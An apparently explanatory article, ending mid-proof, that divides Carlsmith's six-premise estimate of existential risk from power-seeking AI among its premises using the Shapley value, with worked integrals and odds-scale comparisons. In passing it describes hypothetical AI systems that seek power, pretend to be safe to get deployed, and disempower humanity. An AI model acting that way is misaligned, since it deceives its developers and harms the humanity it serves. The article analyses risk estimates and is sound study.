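# Dividing a multi-premise estimate of AI existential risk among its premises with the Shapley value

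## Carlsmith's six premises and how they are multiplied

An existential catastrophe is an event, such as extinction, that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Some researchers estimate the probability of such a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) by splitting the scenario into premises, which are claims that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen in the way they describe. They give each premise a probability and multiply these probabilities to get a product estimate. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among its joint contributors, is one way to divide a product estimate among its premises. No published work seems to have applied the rule to the best-known estimate of this kind, so any such division has to start from the original figures.

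Those figures come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the argument at length but calls it "a leading formulation" of the worry that AI systems will seek power and take it from humanity.

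### The premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over humans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The table gives his premises in plain words, under the short names from a later post, Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

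| Premise | What it claims, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
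| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith argues for some of these numbers much more fully than others. The 65% for timelines is his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research and on expert opinion. He does not defend it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own figure. For incentives, he reasons that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want done. The remaining 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, will do those tasks well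 enough.

Carlsmith found the premise about alignment difficulty the hardest to estimate. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But to count as aligned under this premise, a system only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, and strong selection during training against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. The premise also requires a dangerous system to look attractive to the people deciding whether to deploy it. The system might manage that by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith regards this as fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking out for. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

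If alignment is that hard and the incentives are that strong, Carlsmith thinks serious failures become likely, so he gives the fourth premise 65%. He doesn't go higher because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still far short of the end of human control, so he gives disempowerment only 40%. He admits that he had not thought very much about the last premise. It could fail if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future, and he gives that a 5% chance.

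### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain others are true. The notation P(B | A) stands for "the probability of B given A", and the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying the same step again for each further claim gives the chain rule, which for six premises is

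P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

On Carlsmith's numbers, APS systems become feasible in 650 of 1,000 equally likely futures. Of those 650, 80% have strong incentives to build the systems, which leaves 520. Alignment is much harder in 40% of the 520, or 208. High-impact failures happen in 65% of the 208, about 135, and 40% of those, about 54, end with humanity disempowered. The outcome is an existential catastrophe in 95% of the 54, or about 51 of the original 1,000 futures. The exact product of the six probabilities is 0.051376, or about 5.1%.

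The chain rule does not require the premises to be independent. If two claims each have a probability of 50% and are always true or false together, the second has a probability of 100% given the first. The chain rule therefore correctly gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 as the probability that both are true, whereas multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives 0.25, which is wrong. Thorstad's restatement of the argument drops the conditions and treats the six premises as free-standing claims. That is fine for his purpose, which is to ask whether there are good reasons to believe them, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would not in general give the probability that all six are true.

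The conditions can also change a premise's probability noticeably. In a shorter version of the argument without a separate premise about incentives, Carlsmith lowered the probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, reasoning that a flawed system is less tempting to deploy when the incentives are weak.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He regarded their product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He said he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for these routes, bringing the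 total to 6% or 7%, and called even that adjustment unprincipled.

The inputs matter much more than this correction. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. With six factors, modest differences in each are enough to produce a range this wide. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each to about 40%. His own six have the same product as six premises at 61% each. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

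Carlsmith also had doubts about the method. People may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so set the later probabilities too low. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the product. He had doubts about his own position too, because the whole scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He tried to allow for these last two doubts in his figures, though only hazily.

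In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not revise the six premise figures, so readers cannot tell from the total which of them had changed. Raising both 40% premises to 57% would be enough, for example, but so would many other changes. In his 2023 abridgement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replaced the 2070 deadline with his own lifetime and put the risk that he would live to see AI permanently disempower humanity at "greater than 10%". Later that year he wrote that he had not moved his estimate far towards the lower numbers of a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

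Carlsmith's latest restatement seems to be from late 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. He wrote then that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, but he gave no date or premise probabilities. The 2021 figures are therefore the ones to use for a worked example, since they cover every premise. They record one careful person's judgment in April 2021 and shouldn't be read as a current forecast, especially the 65% for timelines.

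### The same form in other estimates

Other writers still build estimates this way. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive and describe four routes. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, survival could still come through alignment, where the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to do so. Doom requires all four routes to fail, so each route's failure corresponds to a premise in Carlsmith's argument.

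Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the chain rule with a series of four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, someone tosses the second, and so on. Four tails in a row mean destruction. The probability of destruction is the product of each coin's chance of landing tails if tossed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary forecasters. The table shows each forecaster's probability that a route to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

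| Forecaster | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives every route between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, which puts the probability of doom between 32% and 81%. (They print the lower figure as 24%, which looks like a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.) These forecasters are all hypothetical, and their totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues themselves conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose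 the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep doom below 5%, alignment and oversight must then save it in at least three quarters of the remaining cases, and they think believing this takes a good deal of confidence.

The form is also popular on internet forums, where "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for this kind of probability. In the 2026 post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the writer considers eleven claims that would each prevent doom and multiplies to get 42.22%. The lower figure in the title is a weighted average of this result and a superforecaster estimate of 0.88%, which gets 60% of the weight.

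### Odds and logarithms

The strong optimist and the pessimist in the table differ by a factor of nine on every route. Their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 6,561, but their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of just under three. The size of the disagreement depends on the scale used to state it, and so does the size of a premise's effect. The scale of a product estimate therefore matters when dividing it among its premises. Besides plain probability, two other scales are common.

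Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. If P is the probability, the odds for are P/(1 − P) and the odds against are (1 − P)/P. Carlsmith gives incentives 80%, so the odds for are 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four to one. When the probability is small, the odds for are nearly equal to it. His 5.1%, for example, gives odds of 0.054, or about 18.5 to one against. Near certainty, the odds for are much larger than the probability, and going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99.

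The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. With base 2, the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The logarithm of one half is −1, and that of one quarter is −2. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The moderate optimist gives each of the four failures a probability of one half, so the four logarithms are −1 each and add up to −4. Two to the power −4 is 1/16, which is the 6.25% in the table. A premise with probability 1 has a logarithm of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. As a probability approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit. Changing the base would multiply every logarithm by the same factor, so their proportions would stay the same.

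### The question of what drives the estimate

People often say that some claim "drives" the conclusion of such an argument. Thorstad uses the verb when discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would find power useful and so pursue it. Leading arguments for alignment difficulty and for the power-seeking in the fourth premise rest on this idea. He argues that nobody has established a version strong enough "to drive the argument from power-seeking". He means logical support and does not attach a number to it.

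The last column of Carlsmith's table shows how much each premise lowers the estimate, but these reductions depend on the order in which the premises are multiplied. Starting from 100%, timelines lowers the estimate by 35 percentage points, alignment difficulty by 31.2 and catastrophe by only 0.3. Disempowerment has the same probability as alignment difficulty, 40%, but lowers the estimate by just 8.1 points because it comes fifth, when the running product is already small. If these two premises swapped places, their reductions would swap as well. Can the estimate be divided in a way that does not depend on the order, and would the resulting parts show which premise affects it most?

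## The Shapley value and the starting point it needs

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), a paper on games in which groups of players can act together and divide what they earn. Game theorists already assumed that players could judge what any prospect was worth to them. Shapley wanted those prospects to include playing a game, so he looked for a number that measures what a place in the game is worth to each player. The calculation needs only a list of contributors and a total for every subset of them, so the contributors can be premises instead of people.

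### The average over all orders

*The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of two business partners. Alone, the first would earn 1 and the second 2, but together they earn 4. If the first partner starts the business and the second joins, the first adds 1 and the second adds 3. If the second starts it, each adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the first partner 1.5 and the second 2.5, which add up to 4.

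The general definition follows the same steps, starting with a function v that assigns a total, v(S), to every subset S of the contributors, and zero to the empty subset. Contributors join one at a time in some order, and the change in the total when a contributor joins is its marginal contribution in that order. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders, with each order weighted equally. In a later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is a subset of the players.

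With n contributors there are n! orders, where n! (n factorial) means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Two partners have two orders and six premises have 720. Many of these give the same marginal contribution, because it depends only on which contributors came earlier and not on how they were arranged. Grouping the orders by the set S that came before contributor i gives the usual formula for i's value:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

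The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and s is the size of S. The factor s! counts the ways to arrange the contributors before i, and (n − s − 1)! counts the ways to arrange those after it. With six contributors the sum has 32 terms. The empty subset has a weight of 5!/6!, or one sixth, so a contributor's effect when it comes first gets one sixth of the weight in the average. The five subsets with one member have a weight of 1/30 each, so its effect when it comes second also gets one sixth, as does its effect in each later position.

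The Shapley value has four standard properties:

- The values add up to the total for the full set of contributors (efficiency).
- Two contributors have equal values if they would make the same difference to every subset that contains neither of them (symmetry).
- A contributor that never changes the total has a value of zero (the dummy-player property).
- If a total is the sum of two separate totals, each contributor's value is the sum of its values for the two (additivity).

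Efficiency holds because the changes in any single order go from zero to the full total, so their averages also add up to that total. For additivity, suppose the two partners run a shop and a market stall with separate accounts. Dividing each account and adding the results gives each partner the same amount as dividing the combined account. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all these properties. His original paper states three axioms, while textbooks now usually list four, because one of his covered both efficiency and the dummy player property.

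### Two premises, starting from certainty

Suppose an argument has two premises, with probabilities of 50% and 80%, so that the product estimate is 40%. If both premises start at 100% and drop to their actual probabilities one at a time, the estimate falls by 60 percentage points. The order determines how much of that fall each premise accounts for.

| Order | Fall from the 50% premise | Fall from the 80% premise | Total fall |
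|---|---|---|---|
| 50% premise first | 50 points (100 to 50) | 10 points (50 to 40) | 60 points |
| 80% premise first | 40 points (80 to 40) | 20 points (100 to 80) | 60 points |
| Average | 45 points | 15 points | 60 points |

The Shapley values are therefore 45 and 15 points. Dividing each by the total of 60 gives shares of 75% and 25%.

The same numbers also come from correcting a double count. Lowering only the 50% premise reduces the estimate by 50 points, and lowering only the 80% premise reduces it by 20. These reductions add up to 70 points, but lowering both premises reduces the estimate by only 60. If the premises are independent, the extra 10 points are the probability that both are false, 0.5 × 0.2, which the separate figures count twice. The Shapley value subtracts half of this double count from each premise's figure, leaving 50 − 5 = 45 and 20 − 5 = 15. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs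 through Shapley Value* (2025) gives the general version, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Each subset of contributors has a surplus, the part of its total that its smaller subsets do not account for, and the Shapley value divides every surplus equally among the subset's members. Here the pair's surplus is −10 points.

Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, study games of this form. In their example, each device in a network takes part with its own probability, independently of the rest, and the total for a set of devices is the probability that at least one of them takes part. Replace "the device takes part" with "the premise is false" and the total becomes one minus the product of the premise probabilities. For the full set of premises this is the shortfall, the distance between the product estimate and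 certainty. Wei and Wei write each Shapley value as an integral. If pᵢ is the probability of premise i, its value is

φᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏ [1 − (1 − pⱼ)t] dt,

where the product ∏ covers every premise j other than i. As t goes from 0 to 1, all the other premises move together from 100% to their actual probabilities, and the integral is the average of their product along the way. For the 50% premise, the other premise falls steadily from 100% to 80% and averages 90%, so the value is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 points. For the 80% premise the other one averages 75%, and 0.2 × 0.75 gives 15 points. With six premises this is much quicker than listing 720 orders. Wei and Wei also have a formula for the difference between two contributors' values, and it implies that the less probable of two premises always has the larger value when the start is from certainty.

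The successive reductions in Carlsmith's table are the marginal contributions in one of those 720 orders. Alignment difficulty lowers the estimate by 60 percentage points if it comes first and by only 7.7 if it comes last. Its probability is 40% in every order, since the calculation changes only the order of multiplication.

### Why a product needs a starting point

Business partners can divide all their earnings, because without any partners there is no business and earnings start at zero. A product estimate has no equally obvious starting point, because a premise that hasn't been "added" yet still needs some probability. Leaving it out of the multiplication amounts to giving it 100%, while giving it 0% makes the whole product zero. The total to divide among Carlsmith's six premises is a fall of 94.9 points if they all start at 100%, or a rise of 5.1 points if they all start at 0%.

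Dividing a product estimate among its premises requires a starting point, a set of premise probabilities from which to measure the change. The total for a subset of premises is the estimate with those premises at their actual probabilities and the rest at their starting ones, minus the estimate at the starting point. The total for the empty subset is therefore zero, as Shapley's definition requires.

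Three starting points are useful for estimates like Carlsmith's, and each suits a different question. The table applies them to the example with premises at 50% and 80%. For the last row, suppose another forecaster gives those premises 90% and 60%, which multiply to 54%.

| Starting point | Question | Estimate at the start | Value of the 50% premise | Value of the 80% premise | Change to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
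| Certainty | How much does doubt about each premise lower the estimate from 100%? | 100% | −45 | −15 | −60 |
| Falsehood | How much of the estimated risk belongs to each premise, if all are necessary? | 0% | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| Another forecaster | How much does each premise contribute to the gap between two people's estimates? | 54% | −28 | +14 | −14 |

The values in the last row come from the same averaging. Moving the first premise from 90% to 50% lowers the estimate from 54% to 30%, and then moving the second from 60% to 80% raises it to 40%. In the other order, the estimate rises from 54% to 72% and then falls to 40%. The first premise changes the estimate by −24 points in the first order and −32 in the second, while the second premise changes it by +10 and +18. The two values have opposite signs because the forecasters disagree in opposite directions about the two premises.

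Shapley's definition doesn't favour any of these starting points, and there are many others, such as starting every premise at 50%, which might seem neutral. The estimate then starts at 25% and rises by 15 points, all of which are credited to the 80% premise. The 50% premise has a value of zero because its probability doesn't change. When both premises start from certainty, its value is three times the other's.

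### Starting from falsehood gives equal shares

In the table's second row, both premises have the same value even though one is much more probable than the other. This happens for any number of premises that start at 0%, whatever their actual probabilities, provided none is zero. Suppose there are n premises, and the product of their actual probabilities is P. As the premises move from 0% to their actual probabilities one at a time, the product stays at zero until the last one moves, when it becomes P. The last premise in the order therefore has a marginal contribution of P, and all the others have zero. Each premise comes last in (n − 1)! of the n! orders, or 1/n of them, so its Shapley value is P/n and its share is 1/n.

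Each of Carlsmith's premises comes last in 120 of the 720 orders, so each gets one sixth of the 5.1%, or about 0.86 percentage points. The catastrophe premise, at 95%, gets the same share as alignment difficulty, at 40%. Even a premise with a probability of 100% would get one sixth, since the estimate would still be zero with that premise at 0%. Cutting alignment difficulty from 40% to 20% would halve the estimate and all six values but leave every share at one sixth. The shares depend only on the number of premises, so splitting one of the six in two would raise its combined share to 2/7. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect for contributors who register under several names.

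Game theorists call this structure a unanimity game. The total is a fixed value if every member of a particular group is present, and zero otherwise. In the lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Airiau proves the equal split from the properties alone, without counting orders. If a set lacks two members of the required group, adding either one makes no difference because the other is still missing, so by symmetry any two members have equal values. Anyone outside the group is a dummy player with a value of zero. The members' values must therefore add up to the total, and each of the n members gets 1/n of it. The proof uses the individual premise probabilities only through their product P, which is the total.

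An extreme case of one of Shapley's own examples has this structure. In his 1967 paper, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants can work it. Neither the landlord nor the peasants can produce a crop alone. To find the landlord's value, Shapley puts him in each position in the order and averages the crop that the peasants ahead of him could produce on his land. Suppose there are five peasants and the crop fails unless all five work. The landlord then adds nothing in the first five positions and the whole crop in the sixth, so his value is one sixth of the crop, the same as each peasant's.

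### Removing premises one at a time

A simpler way to measure how much a premise matters is to ask how far the full estimate would fall if that premise were false. For any of Carlsmith's six premises, it would fall from 5.1% to zero, because the argument needs all of them. Each premise, considered separately, therefore accounts for all of the risk, but the six answers add up to 30.8 percentage points, or 600% of the risk to be divided.

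Jackson and colleagues use a case like this to explain why a group cannot simply pay each member what it would lose without them. If a project earns 1 with everyone present and nothing otherwise, the group would lose 1 if any member left, so it would have to pay each member 1 with only 1 to divide. Removing premises one at a time causes the same problem because it treats every premise as the last in the order, when only one can be last. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and each premise comes last in one sixth of them. Each premise's average contribution is therefore one sixth of the 5.1%, and the six values add up to 100% of the risk.

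Changing one premise at a time also fails to divide the shortfall correctly, though the error is smaller. In the two-premise example, raising the 50% premise to certainty lifts the estimate from 40% to 80%, and raising only the 80% premise lifts it to 50%. These gains of 40 and 10 points add up to 50, which is 10 less than the 60-point shortfall. Starting with both premises certain and lowering each one separately gives falls of 50 and 20 points, which add up to 10 more than the shortfall. With two premises, averaging the results of these two methods gives the Shapley values of 45 and 15. With more than two, the average must also include the cases where a premise is changed after some of the others but before the rest.

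## Shares on the probability and odds scales

Carlsmith's six premises together lower the probability from 100% to 5.1%, a fall of 94.9 percentage points. The integral that Wei and Wei use is enough to divide this fall among the premises. Its derivation is short and makes the shares easier to interpret.

### From random orders to an integral

Suppose each premise draws an arrival time between 0 and 1, independently of the others and with every time equally likely. Sorting the premises by arrival time then produces each of the 720 orders with the same probability. Suppose premise i arrives at time t. Any other premise j has arrived before it with probability t. If j has arrived, it multiplies the estimate by its actual probability pⱼ. If it hasn't, it is still at 100% and multiplies the estimate by 1. Its average factor is

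(1 − t) × 1 + t × pⱼ = 1 − t(1 − pⱼ).

Because the arrival times are independent, the average of the product of these factors is the product of their averages. Premise i then multiplies the estimate by pᵢ, which lowers it by a fraction 1 − pᵢ. Averaging over all arrival times gives

φᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏ [1 − t(1 − pⱼ)] dt,

where the product covers the premises other than i.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found the general result behind this formula. In any subset, a contributor is either in or out. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, filled in the cases between. Let each contributor j take part with its own probability xⱼ, independently of the rest. The extended total f(x₁, …, xₙ) is the average of the totals for all the subsets that might result. For the shortfall it is

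f(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 − ∏ [1 − xⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

with the product now over all the premises. Setting every xⱼ to 0 or 1 recovers the original totals.

Owen's theorem states that contributor i's Shapley value is the slope of f in the direction of xᵢ, averaged over t from 0 to 1 with every participation probability set to t. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that slope as i's expected marginal contribution when every other contributor joins with probability t. For the shortfall, this is the same as the arrival-time argument, and averaging the slope of the f above gives the same integral.

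Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, prove the formula for products in a different setting, where they divide a statistical model's prediction among its inputs. One of their options replaces each absent factor with 1, which amounts to starting from certainty. Their proof rests on an identity for the weights in Shapley's formula:

s! (n − s − 1)! / n! = ∫₀¹ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dt.

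With six premises and one of them ahead of i, both sides equal 1/30.

### The working for alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty has a probability of 40%, so the factor in front of the integral is 0.6. The other five premises fall short of certainty by 0.35, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. Their product at time t is

(1 − 0.35t)² × (1 − 0.2t) × (1 − 0.6t) × (1 − 0.05t),

which multiplies out to

1 − 1.55t + 0.8775t² − 0.222125t³ + 0.0238t⁴ − 0.000735t⁵.

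At t = 0 this is 1, and at t = 1 it is 0.12844, the product of the other five probabilities. To integrate from 0 to 1, divide each coefficient by one more than its power of t:

1 − 0.775 + 0.2925 − 0.05553 + 0.00476 − 0.00012 = 0.46661.

The Shapley value is 0.6 × 0.46661 = 0.27996, or 28.0 percentage points. Dividing by the shortfall of 94.86 points gives a share of 29.5%.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration that Mohammadi and colleagues use, avoids the need to multiply out the brackets. It is exact for a product of this kind when the number of evaluation points is at least half the number of factors in the game. Six premises need three points, at t = 0.1127, 0.5 and 0.8873, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. For alignment difficulty, the product at those points is 0.836, 0.418 and 0.175, and the weighted average is again 0.467. A small spreadsheet can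 handle the whole calculation.

The same steps for all six premises give these results:

| Premise | Probability that it is false | Integral | Shapley value | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | 0.416 | 14.6 points | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 20% | 0.394 | 7.9 points | 8.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 0.467 | 28.0 points | 29.5% |
| High-impact failures | 35% | 0.416 | 14.6 points | 15.3% |
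| Disempowerment | 60% | 0.467 | 28.0 points | 29.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 0.375 | 1.9 points | 2.0% |

Before rounding, the values add up to exactly 94.8624 points. The two premises at 40% together account for 59% of the shortfall. Averaged over all orders, disempowerment lowers the estimate by nearly twice as much as timelines, although in Carlsmith's order it lowers the estimate by far less than timelines does.

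With certainty as the baseline, a less probable premise always has a larger value, so the ranking can be read off the six inputs. The calculation shows how large each share is. It uses only those six numbers. Timelines and high-impact failures tie at 15.3% because Carlsmith gave both 65%, although he argued for one figure in his report and simply stated the other.

### Dividing each failure among the false premises

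Work on the "probability game" gives the integral a more concrete meaning. *The Shapley value for the probability game*, by Hou, Xu and colleagues, introduced this game, in which each player tries to hit a target, and its Shapley value. The game has the same form as Wei and Wei's network game, so a hit corresponds to a false premise.

Dehez (2023), in *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions*, gives two formulas for the Shapley value of this game. One divides the probability of each possible outcome, in which some players succeed and the rest miss, equally among the players who succeed. Applied to premises, it divides the probability of each combination of true and false premises equally among the false ones.

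In the earlier example, with premises at 50% and 80%, there is a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) that only the 50% premise is false, a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that only the 80% premise is false, and a 10% chance that both are false. Splitting the last case equally gives the 50% premise 40 + 5 = 45 points and the 80% premise 10 + 5 = 15, the same values as before.

If each premise is an independent biased coin that comes up true with the probability Carlsmith gives it, all six come up true 5.1% of the time. Exactly one is false 22.5% of the time, exactly two 36.1%, exactly three 26.2%, and four or more 10.1%. If the false premises share the blame equally, the integral for a premise is the average fraction it bears when it is false. That fraction is 46.7% for alignment difficulty and only 37.5% for catastrophe, because more of the other premises are false on average when catastrophe is false. The other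 five premises include both 40% premises for catastrophe, but only one for alignment difficulty. Alignment difficulty is therefore 12 times as likely to be false as catastrophe, but its Shapley value is about 15 times as large.

The coins are only an aid to the arithmetic. They give every premise a truth value in every future, including futures in which an earlier premise has failed, and Carlsmith's conditional probabilities don't apply to those futures.

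Dehez also points out that a player's value is its own probability of success multiplied by a factor that depends only on the other players. *Sharing a collective probability of success* (Dehez, 2023) showed that, for these games, the Shapley value is the only rule that has this proportionality property, distributes the whole total and treats equal players equally. This is a useful alternative to the usual justification from additivity, which concerns the sum of two games. It isn't obvious why someone dividing a single product estimate should care about additivity. Proportionality is easier to accept here, because the product estimate is itself proportional to each premise's probability when the others are held fixed.

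Halving a premise's probability of being false halves its value in points but reduces its share by less than half. Suppose Carlsmith raised the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 70%, halving its probability of being false. Its value would fall from 28.0 points to 14.0. But the product estimate would rise to 9.0% and the shortfall would shrink to 91.0 points, so its share would fall from 29.5% to 15.4%.

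### The probability that the catastrophe does not happen

Carlsmith worried that his framing of the argument might affect the numbers people gave, so he added versions in positive terms, about humanity being fine instead of doomed. Once the six probabilities are fixed, this reframing does not change the shares. The probability that the catastrophe does not happen in the way he describes is 1 − P, so a premise that lowers P raises 1 − P by the same amount.

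In Carlsmith's order, for example, alignment difficulty lowers the risk by 31.2 points, from 52% to 20.8%, and raises its complement by the same amount, from 48% to 79.2%. The two changes are equal and opposite at every step of every order, so the two sets of Shapley values differ only in sign, as do their totals, −94.9 and +94.9 points. Dividing each value by its total cancels the signs, so alignment difficulty accounts for 29.5% of both the fall in the risk and the rise in its complement.

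That works because subtracting a number from 1 reverses the direction of each change but keeps its size. On the odds scale, going from the risk to its complement inverts the fraction P/(1 − P), which also alters the size of each change.

### Odds for the conclusion

The odds for the conclusion, P/(1 − P), are infinite at certainty because the denominator is zero. At Carlsmith's estimate, they are 0.054. The drop from certainty to that estimate is therefore infinite, so the Shapley formula has no finite total to divide among the premises.

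Starting a little below certainty does not help much. If the premises estimated at 50% and 80% both start at 99.9%, the odds for the conclusion fall from 499 to 0.67. Moving the 50% premise first lowers the odds to about 1.0, and moving the 80% premise first lowers them to about 4.0. Whichever premise moves first accounts for nearly the whole fall, and each moves first in half of the orders, so the 50% premise gets a share of 50.3% and the 80% premise gets 49.7%. With Carlsmith's six premises, all the shares approach one sixth as the starting point approaches certainty.

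When every premise starts out false, the odds for the conclusion are always finite, but they split equally among the premises, just as the probability does. Each premise gets one sixth of the total odds of 0.054, or 0.009.

Under Bayes' rule, odds multiply when independent pieces of evidence bear on a single claim, and Mohammadi and colleagues apply their formula to classifiers that work this way. Multiplying the odds of several claims does not, however, give the odds that all of them are true. Two independent claims at even odds have a 25% chance of both being true, which is odds of one to three, whereas multiplying their odds would give one to one.

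### Odds against the conclusion

The odds against are zero at certainty and 18.5 at Carlsmith's estimate, so from certainty there is a finite rise to divide. (From falsehood the odds against are the ones that start at infinity.) They follow a simple rule. The odds against equal 1/P − 1, so adding 1 to them gives 1/P. Since P is the product of the premise probabilities, 1/P is the product of their reciprocals:

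1 + odds against the conclusion = ∏ (1 + odds against premise i).

Compound interest works the same way. The odds against Carlsmith's premises, in order, are 54%, 25%, 150%, 54%, 150% and 5%. A deposit of 1 that earns those rates in successive years grows to about 19.5, of which 18.5 is interest.

| Premise | Odds against the premise | Odds added in Carlsmith's order | Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
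| Timelines | 0.54 | 0.54 | 2.83 | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.53 | 8.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.50 | 2.88 | 5.45 | 29.5% |
| High-impact failures | 0.54 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 15.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.50 | 11.09 | 5.45 | 29.5% |
| Catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 2.0% |

The six premises' own odds add up to 4.4. The other 14.1 comes from compounding, so a premise's marginal contribution depends heavily on its position in the order. *Cooperative product games* (Dehez, 2023) analyses games of this form, in which each player multiplies what the others have produced and the total is the product minus 1. A player's marginal contribution grows as more players join, so it is largest when the player joins last and smallest when the player joins first.

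The shortfall does the opposite. In Carlsmith's order, alignment difficulty lowers the probability by 31.2 points and disempowerment lowers it by 8.1. On the scale of odds against, alignment difficulty adds 2.88 and disempowerment adds 11.09. So which of the two premises looks more important in that order depends on the scale. But the Shapley shares in the last column exactly match the shares of the shortfall.

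### Why the shares are identical

The proof uses the dual of a game. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, define the dual v* of a game v by

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S),

where N is the full set of contributors and N∖S is everyone outside S. So while v(S) is the total when S comes first, v*(S) is what S adds when it comes last. In voting, the dual switches attention from the groups that can pass a motion to the groups that can block one. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) gives the name self-duality to the property that a voter's measured power is the same either way.

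The Shapley value has this property for every game. Suppose contributor i joins after the members of S in some order. Its marginal contribution in the dual is

v*(S with i) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖S without i).

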